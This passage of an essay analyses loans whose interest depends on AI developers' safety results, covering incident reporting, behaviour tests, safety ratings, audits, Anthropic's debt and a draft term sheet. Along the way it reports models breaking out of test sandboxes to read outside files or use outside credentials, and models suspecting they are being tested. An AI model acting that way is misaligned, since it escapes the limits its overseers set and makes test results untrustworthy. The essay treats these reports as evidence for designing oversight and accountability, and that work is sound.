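That search had missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious as these four.

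A loan that charged for each incident would have given Anthropic a financial reason not to begin the review, share transcripts with METR or widen the search.

Disputes over severity would cause similar trouble. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low severity and reported it "for transparency". A loan that counted only serious incidents, as graded by the developer, would exclude this one. But if every incident counted, the developer might stop mentioning minor ones.

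An incident rate would at least allow for growth, because a developer whose models do ten times as much work will probably have more incidents. But it has the same weakness as emissions per unit of revenue. A developer could lower its rate by adding many harmless tasks to the total.

Measuring how quickly the developer reports an incident is safer than counting incidents, because the developer doesn't lose its discount by finding one. The contract must still define when the reporting period starts. Anthropic disclosed the January incident on September 9, about eight months after it happened but between 9 and 39 days after finding it. Anthropic would clearly have missed a 30-day limit that ran from the incident itself. If the limit ran from discovery, the result would depend on which day in August Anthropic found the transcripts.

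Starting the deadline when a developer discovers a problem is fairer, but a developer that never searches for problems would never be late. The loan could require a minimum search, such as a yearly review of a random sample of transcripts, with an outsider also reviewing part of the sample.

An auditor could also test a developer's monitoring by planting, say, 100 realistic transcripts of serious misbehaviour among the developer's records, without saying where, and counting how many the monitoring caught. A developer that found 80 would score 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. This measure would reward the developer for looking harder, though only for incidents that resemble the planted ones. Nobody appears to have used it in a loan.

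Governments may take over part of this job. In October 2026, a US government task force told AI developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If a law set a reporting deadline, the loan principles would require a target that went further than the law.

### How quickly test scores go out of date

Behaviour tests come closest to measuring the risk that lenders would want to price. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model works in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the evaluators record whether it uses credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released five months later, in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

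A loan signed in June with a target of halving the 39% rate within a year would have looked ambitious. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in September, so the developer could then have let the rate rise fivefold and still met the target.

The new rate is also a poor starting point for the next target. In a test with 500 scenarios, a model with a true rate of 3.1% could produce about 8 to 23 cases through chance alone. If the next target required halving the rate again, a model whose true rate had halved would have about an even chance of missing it. Running thousands of scenarios would reduce the effect of chance, but that would not help if the scenarios no longer resembled the situations in which models cause harm.

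The fall from 39% to 3.1% may well reflect a real improvement, and Anthropic had good reason to work on this problem after the summer's incidents. But a lender could not tell from the score alone whether the improvement was real. A developer that knows the test can train its models to avoid that behaviour without making them more cautious in general. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) also discusses how models often suspect that they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

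Tests of dangerous capabilities go out of date because models become too good at them. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks. A loan target that depended on such a limit would have had no result in June 2026.

Capability scores would also give developers an incentive to test less thoroughly. Evaluators have to work hard to draw out a model's best performance, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts. If a developer paid more interest whenever its model tested as dangerous, it would save money by skipping some of that work. A loan should therefore not raise the interest rate for the capability itself, though it could raise the rate if the developer fails to add the safeguards that a dangerous result requires.

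Figures from real use can be just as ambiguous. In early tests, Fable 5.2's safety filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic says the new filters are equally robust, which would mean they raise fewer false alarms, but filters that let more dangerous requests through could produce the same drop. The number of blocked requests cannot be a target by itself, because neither a high number nor a low one is clearly good.

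Some of the instability comes from the testing method, and outsiders could reduce it. An independent evaluator could write new scenarios each year, keep them secret from developers, and run both last year's model and the new one on them. The evaluator could also include competitors' models for comparison. Someone would have to pay for this every year. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes an expanding set of safety benchmarks but finds that the infrastructure for responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment.

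### Spending shares and outside ratings

The share of spending that goes to safety fails most of the tests, as OpenAI's 20% computing pledge showed. The available figures are also too vague to set a baseline. AI Frontiers puts the leading developers' spending on safety research and compliance at "hundreds of millions annually", without giving a source or defining what counts. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) includes the allocation of computing power among the things AI companies could disclose in a standard form. Until developers agree on such a form, two companies that each report spending 10% on safety could be doing very different amounts of safety work.

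Lenders could use an outside rating instead of choosing among the other measures, as some sustainability-linked loans do with ESG ratings. The *AI Safety Index* is the obvious candidate. Seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a company survey that cover 37 indicators, and the institute averages their grades.

The index began in 2024 with six companies, and the December 2025 edition covered eight, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Between that edition and the July 2026 one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A target based on rank would be a bad idea, because Meta could have gained one of those places through xAI's decline without improving.

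A target based on letter grades would be better, but small differences could decide the result. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the underlying scores:

| Company | Score | Grade | Score needed for the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.3 |

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If all seven experts grade all six areas and the 42 grades count equally, raising one grade by a single step adds about 0.007 to the overall score, so raising three would have been enough. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a borrower that had to pay more interest because of them could not find out which expert to challenge. A loan could instead adjust the rate gradually with the numerical score, so that a small difference in score would change the interest only slightly.

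The overall grade also combines areas that a lender might want to assess separately. Anthropic's grades run from D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI, to B+ for sharing information. If the six areas count equally, a company that went from a D to a B for sharing information would gain a third of a point overall, about one grade step, without making its models any safer. More openness is useful, but lenders would be paying for it through a loan meant to reward safety.

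The grades can also be out of date. The July 2026 edition used evidence collected up to June 3, so it did not cover the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late July. A lender setting an interest rate in November would have relied on grades that left out the year's most important incidents. A purpose-built Catastrophic Risk Index could update faster, but someone would still have to decide how much each kind of evidence should count.

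### Who could check the figures?

Most outside checks on AI developers are evaluations of a particular model, carried out with limited access. For example, METR tested Mythos 5.2 through the interface that customers' software uses, and Anthropic gave it some further information, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was not paid for the work. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final text.

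Because METR is not paid, it avoids one conflict of interest that affects second-party opinions. But it still depends on the developer for access, and lenders would be unlikely to accept a verification report that the borrower had been free to edit. In a separate assessment published on November 5, METR used much more internal information to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

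*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers, describes a full audit, in which auditors would have secure access to confidential information and would check the developer's safety claims against relevant standards. They would examine internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as its public products. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Outside testing at the start of 2026 roughly matched the lowest level, according to The Decoder.

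A confidential audit would suit lenders, who need a reliable result but don't need to publish the details. Tomei and colleagues describe audits as a middle way between secrecy, which prevents outside scrutiny, and full disclosure, which could expose a company's technology.

Under the European Union's code of practice, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access for testing, Fortune (2026) reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, leaves more to the developer, writing that the right mix of third-party assessments depends on factors such as the risks of concern, how close a model is to a dangerous threshold and what expertise the company has in-house. A lender could not leave that choice to the developer, which might then commission an assessment only when it expected a good result.

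The largest change is due by December 31, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by then, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

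These promises are a weak basis for a loan so far. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that they are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The auditors could also start a month before the standards they might audit against are in place. Each company's standards will be internal, so two auditors could reach favourable conclusions about companies that had promised very different things.

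Hiring an auditor would not be an ambitious target for these six companies either, because they have already agreed to do it. A lender could also require the auditor to report by a fixed date, give lenders the full list of serious findings and confirm when the developer had fixed each one. Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Brundage launched AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent AI audits, in January 2026. By then it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for a staff of 14.

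A loan signed in early 2027 could therefore start by measuring whether the developer publishes evaluations and reports incidents promptly, and how well its monitoring performs in a test. Audit findings could be added once the first audits had shown how many serious weaknesses a developer typically has and how long they take to fix. Lenders could also receive a score from a behaviour test, but it would not affect the interest rate until the same test had given sensible results for several generations of models.

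## What would safety-linked debt inherit, and what could be written differently?

A lender can influence an AI developer only if the developer wants its money. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised most of their own funds by selling shares, which have no interest rate to adjust. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion from private investors. In November it went public and sold about $81 billion of shares. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) puts the sale at $93.5 billion, which appears to include extra shares the underwriters could buy. Seven suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, 2026). OpenAI was still private in November, when Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) described its latest round.

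Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the public sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company with that much cash can turn down a loan whose terms it dislikes.

This could change. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of contractual commitments, mostly for computing, and that about half fall due by the end of 2030. Some of these contracts have conditions or can be cancelled, but Anthropic will probably need to borrow unless its revenue keeps growing very fast.

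### What developers already borrow

Bank credit lines came first. SFNet's *Anthropic Closes $2.5 Billion Credit Facility* (2025) reports that facility and a $4 billion line that OpenAI obtained in October 2024. By September 2026, Anthropic had a five-year line of $15 billion, according to 董's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级* (2026).

Much larger sums go through special purpose vehicles, which are companies created for a single deal. A vehicle borrows money, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. In the first such deal, the chip supplier Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. Similarly, the cloud company Oracle sold shares and bonds in November to help pay for OpenAI's data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

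| Debt behind Anthropic's computing and operations | Amount | Borrower | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank credit line | Up to $15 billion | Anthropic | 75 bp above a benchmark rate with an A rating, 125 bp with BBB− |
| Notes to Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Anthropic | 9%, or 13% in a "Breach Period" |
| First chip financing | $35 billion | Special purpose vehicle | 5.75% on senior debt, about 8.5% on junior debt |
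| Second chip financing | $63 billion | Special purpose vehicle | – |

The rates on the first chip financing come from *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The junior debt exposes investors to Anthropic's own credit risk, and they charge 275 bp more for it than for the senior debt.

A safety clause would need few new legal mechanisms, because the margin on Anthropic's credit line already changes with the company's credit rating. Many corporate loans work this way. The margin on the chipmaker AMD's line, for example, ranges from 50 to 80 basis points. A safety-linked loan would use a safety result in place of the rating. On Anthropic's line, the difference between an A and a BBB− rating would come to $75 million a year if the company drew the full $15 billion.

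The Broadcom notes have a far larger step-up than most sustainability-linked debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%, a difference of 400 bp, or 16 times the usual 25 bp. If Anthropic issued all $42 billion during such a period, it would owe an extra $1.68 billion a year, although the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. These terms suggest that Anthropic will accept a large penalty when it wants the money and the lender insists.

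Rijo also reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contract. If a delayed release made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose access to far more money than a safety-linked loan would save it.

### How large would the step-up have to be?

A 25 bp step-up on $10 billion of debt costs $25 million a year. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, they took in $25 million about every two hours.

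That comparison exaggerates how weak the penalty is, because delaying a release costs a developer only the profit on sales it never recovers. Suppose Anthropic could meet a safety target by releasing its next model a month late. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. The delay would cost Anthropic less than that, because customers would keep paying for the older models and many who wanted the new one would buy it a month later.

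Nobody outside the company knows how large that loss would be, so the table assumes that Anthropic temporarily loses 10% of its sales. The profit on those sales could be as low as 11%, its adjusted operating margin for the quarter. It could also be close to 100%, because the company must pay for most of its chips and staff whether or not it makes the sales.

Under the incentive condition, a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected penalty by more than it costs. The table applies this condition to a $10 billion loan whose rate rises for one year after a missed target, and ignores discounting.

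| Sales lost | Profit on those sales | Cost of the delay | Step-up needed if the delay turns certain failure into certain success | Step-up needed if it raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for one month | 11% | $62 million | 62 bp | 154 bp |
| 10% for one month | 100% | $560 million | 560 bp | 1,400 bp |
| 10% for six months | 100% | $3.4 billion | 3,360 bp | 8,400 bp |

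The usual 25 bp is too small in every case. Even the 400 bp in the Broadcom notes would justify only the cheapest delay. In the last row, customers who switch to a competitor stay there for half a year, and no lender could charge enough interest to make up for that.

A 25 bp step-up could still justify cheaper safety work. The developer could sensibly spend up to $10 million to raise its chance of success from 50% to 90%. That might pay for finishing evaluations before a release or fixing an auditor's findings on time, provided the work did not delay the release.

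A clause covering more money would need a smaller step-up. The two chip financings total $98 billion, so a 150 bp step-up would add $1.47 billion a year, enough to justify the $560 million delay even if the delay raises the chance of success only from 50% to 90%. Anthropic isn't the borrower in these deals, so the clause would have to go into the lease and raise the rent. Cape Fear Advisors put the rent on one Broadcom lease at about $125.2 billion over five years. A 1% surcharge on that rent would cost Anthropic about $250 million a year.

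Lenders could also hold back money. EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026) reports that the first hardware from the second deal should arrive in 2027. If the lenders released each later stage of funding only after a satisfactory audit, a failed audit would deprive Anthropic of computing power, which probably matters more to it than interest. But Broadcom would then sell fewer chips, and the lenders would weaken the business whose rent repays them.

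### Who would lend on these terms?

Banks have competed hard to lend to Anthropic without any safety terms. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described banks vying for position. In September, 财联社's *Anthropic全力冲刺“世纪IPO* (2026) named 17 banks in the enlarged credit line and said Anthropic had asked the most active ones for about $1.25 billion each.

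Besides earning interest, several of the banks hoped to win roles in the share sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic may expand credit facility beyond 10 bn ahead of IPO*. Cape Fear Advisors reports an underwriters' fee of about 56 cents a share, which comes to roughly $550 million on the base offering. A bank that insisted on a safety clause would have risked its part of those fees, and Anthropic could have replaced it with another lender.

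A safety label might attract other investors, but nobody has shown that they would pay extra for it. If they paid the 1.2 bp premium that Feldhütter and colleagues estimated for sustainability-linked bonds, a developer would save $1.2 million a year on $10 billion of debt, which might not cover the audits. Sustainability-linked debt also began with advantages that safety-linked debt lacks, such as funds with environmental mandates and banks with sustainable lending goals.

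Investors who depend on Anthropic's rent for years have a stronger reason to care about safety. If a serious incident drove away customers or led a government to restrict its models, Anthropic might struggle to pay. They might therefore want early warning of poor safety practices, and a higher interest rate if those practices got worse. But they would care about harm to Anthropic's finances, and an AI system can do other kinds of harm. For example, criminals might use a stolen model to attack hospitals, and the developer could still pay its rent on time.

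Lenders may gain bargaining power if Anthropic's credit rating is below investment grade. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers were pressing for investment-grade ratings for both companies, but fund managers quoted by Radar Digital expect about BB for Anthropic, which is below that level. In the FCA's review, weaker borrowers accepted sustainability penalties about ten times as large as investment-grade companies did. A developer rated BB might have to accept more conditions too, though its lenders would probably ask for financial protection first.

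A developer could also take on safety-linked debt voluntarily. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against other aims, including the responsible development of AI. Its directors could therefore defend a slightly more expensive loan, though the law does not oblige them to take one. The developers most willing to sign would probably be those that expected to pass the tests anyway.

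That leaves governments, which could require a safety clause in large loans so that a developer couldn't avoid it by switching to a less demanding lender. AI Frontiers suggests a similar rule for insurance, in which regulators could require a minimum amount of catastrophe cover as a condition of a developer's licence. But a government with the power to require a safety clause could also require the safeguards directly.

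### Bonds whose holders lose money when AI causes harm

Under two existing proposals, investors would lose money if the issuer's AI system caused a defined harm. This would give them the opposite incentive from a normal sustainability-linked bond, which pays investors more when the issuer misses a target.

The first is the AI catastrophe bond described at the start. Five developers sharing $500 million of cover equally would have $100 million each. Even if a better score on the proposed Catastrophic Risk Index cut a developer's yearly price from 14% to 10% of its cover, the developer would save only $4 million a year. This is less than a fifteenth of the cost of the cheapest delay in the table above, so the surcharge would have little effect on when a developer released a model.

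Writing the trigger (the event that releases the money) is also difficult. AI Frontiers considers three kinds:

- A court award is accurate, but victims could wait years for the money.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more resources than a set limit, allows fast payment but may not match the real damage.
- Total losses across the industry avoid arguments about whose model was to blame, but make careful developers pay for careless ones.

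Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update crashed computers worldwide, as an example of triggers that did not match actual losses. AI Frontiers suggests combining two of the triggers, so that a technical failure would set the money aside and a court ruling would release it. That would protect the money for victims, though they would still have to wait for the court.

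Investors might also dislike the timing of their losses. A hurricane has little effect on most shares, but an AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall at the same time as the bond. AI Frontiers describes this as an opportunity for hedge funds that hold the bond and bet against technology shares. It also argues that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. That is possible, but investors might equally stay away because the index was new or the trigger was badly written.

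The second proposal, for "AI risk bonds", targets failures of current AI systems, such as confident falsehoods that cause damage. Each developer would choose its own trigger and publish it before the sale. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would decide what return to demand.

The proposal includes a simple model of that return. An investor can put one dollar into a safe asset and get back r, or buy the bond and get back R unless the trigger occurs, in which case the investor loses everything. If q is the chance of that and a measures the investor's dislike of risk, the two choices are equally attractive when:

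1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR))

The left side is the investor's satisfaction from the safe asset. The right side is the satisfaction from the bond, multiplied by the chance of being repaid. Solving for R gives the return the bond must offer:

R = −(1/a) × ln[1 − (1 − e^(−ar)) / (1 − q)]

Suppose the safe asset returns 4%, so r is 1.04, and a is 1.

| Chance of the trigger | Return the bond must offer |
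|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 14.1% |

A developer that persuaded investors it had cut the chance from 5% to 2% would pay 6.3 percentage points less. If the chance were above about 35%, investors would not buy the bond at any return.

This is a much larger reward for safety than 25 bp, but the developer can also earn it by choosing a trigger that will almost never occur. A bond that paid out only after a billion-dollar court judgment would have a very low q and therefore a low return, even if the developer's models caused a lot of smaller harms. Investors in the proposal's model lose money only when the trigger occurs, so they have no financial reason to object to a definition that is too narrow, despite the proposal's prediction that the market would punish weak definitions with higher yields. Victims would object, but they do not set the price, so a regulator or auditor would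 have to enforce a minimum standard for triggers.

Both kinds of bond also reduce the developer's own loss from a disaster, which could make the developer less careful unless the price responded quickly to its conduct.

### A draft term sheet

The draft below is for a five-year, $10 billion loan that an AI developer draws in full at the start. Each clause is meant to address one fault seen in sustainability-linked debt.

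| Subject | Fault in earlier contracts | Draft term |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The cost was too small to matter | A missed test raises the rate by 200 bp for a year, and a second miss within that year makes it 400 bp |
| Tests | Many tests came late in the debt's life | The first test comes after three months, followed by one every quarter |
| Early repayment | Some borrowers could leave before paying much | The borrower gives six months' notice, the tests continue, and it pays any remaining increase when it leaves |
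| Changes to targets | A majority of lenders could agree to easier ones | The safety framework at signing applies until every lender accepts a weaker one |
| Verifier | The borrower chose its own checker | A neutral body assigns one from an approved list, and the borrower pays |
| Recipient | Lenders earned more from failure, or had no reason to collect | Lenders keep a quarter of the increase, and an independent fund receives the rest |
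| Publicity | Loan targets and results could stay secret | The borrower publishes the targets, each result and any change in the rate within 30 days |

The higher rate would cost the developer $200 million after one miss. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 90% would therefore save an expected $80 million, which is enough to justify the cheapest one-month delay, at $62 million, but far less than the $560 million delay would cost. A step-up large enough to justify the more expensive delay would make the debt so costly that the developer would almost certainly borrow elsewhere.

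Frequent tests make accidental failures more expensive for the developer. A careful developer with a 5% chance of failing each quarterly test by accident would fail at least one in about 19% of years. After the first year, these failures alone would cost it an average of about 40 bp, or $40 million a year. The loan could reduce this cost by using several targets. The Chancery Lane Project's model clauses, which also use quarterly tests, raise the margin only if the borrower meets fewer than half of its targets. Even quarterly tests can miss a risky release made the day after a test, so the contract should add a test before each major release.

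The six-month notice period is there because a developer may have enough cash to repay the loan without refinancing. General Mills would have had to refinance at a higher rate to escape its step-up, whereas Anthropic could repay $10 billion from cash. Without notice, a developer could pass a test, repay the next day and then drop a safeguard. Six months would normally include two more tests. The borrower would lose some flexibility. If it found a loan at a rate 50 bp lower, waiting six months to switch would cost it $25 million on $10 billion of debt. A developer that planned further ahead could still repay before dropping a safeguard.

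Safety frameworks are weak promises because developers can change them, a problem the draft's clause on changing targets addresses. The Chancery Lane Project's clauses let a borrower amend its sustainability strategy only with the consent of a majority of lenders, and they remove the loan's sustainability-linked label if talks about new targets fail. The draft instead keeps the old targets in force if talks fail, so a developer cannot end the penalty by refusing to agree to new ones.

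This will sometimes delay sensible changes. A developer might need to replace an outdated test within weeks, and the credit departments of 17 banks are poorly equipped to judge whether the new one is weaker. The verifier could judge that instead, and the lenders would vote only if it considered the new test weaker. The clause can't improve a framework that was too weak at signing, or stop the developer from abandoning its public framework and paying the higher rate.

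The draft takes its method for choosing a verifier from the AI risk bond proposal, in which a neutral third party assigns auditors in rotation and the auditors may not sell other services to the same company. The lenders should not choose alone, because they would earn $50 million if the verifier found a miss. Each new verifier would need access to the developer's confidential systems and time to understand them. No neutral body exists to make the assignments, and even an honest verifier cannot measure a danger that nobody has a good test for.

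Splitting the penalty between the lenders and the fund gives the lenders a reason to enforce it but less to gain if the developer fails. It also makes the loan more expensive for the developer. If the developer pays an average of 40 bp a year in penalties because of bad luck, lenders who kept the whole penalty should accept a starting rate about 40 bp lower. Lenders who keep a quarter should give up only 10 bp, so the developer loses the other 30 bp, or $30 million a year. The fund needs the same safeguards as a charity that receives a penalty, and it should have no part in the tests because it gains when the developer fails.

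A developer listed on a stock exchange would still need the publicity clause. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its registration, but American rules let a company black out terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. A $25 million penalty could easily qualify for a company of Anthropic's size. The clause would therefore forbid either side from hiding the targets or results, except for security weaknesses that attackers could use. The developer would risk bad publicity every time it missed a target. That risk may worry it more than the interest does, but would also make it less willing to sign. Publication would have little effect if customers and staff didn't care.

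None of these terms can make the penalty match the largest possible harm. Suppose skipping a safeguard added a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm would be $10 billion, as much as the entire loan, while the penalty for a first miss is $200 million. If the lenders raised the penalty to $10 billion, no developer would borrow from them. The lenders would also have no financial reason to ask for that much, because they could lose only what they lent, and nearly all of the damage would fall on other people. After a disaster that killed millions of people or left nobody able to control the system, the borrower might no longer exist to pay the penalty.
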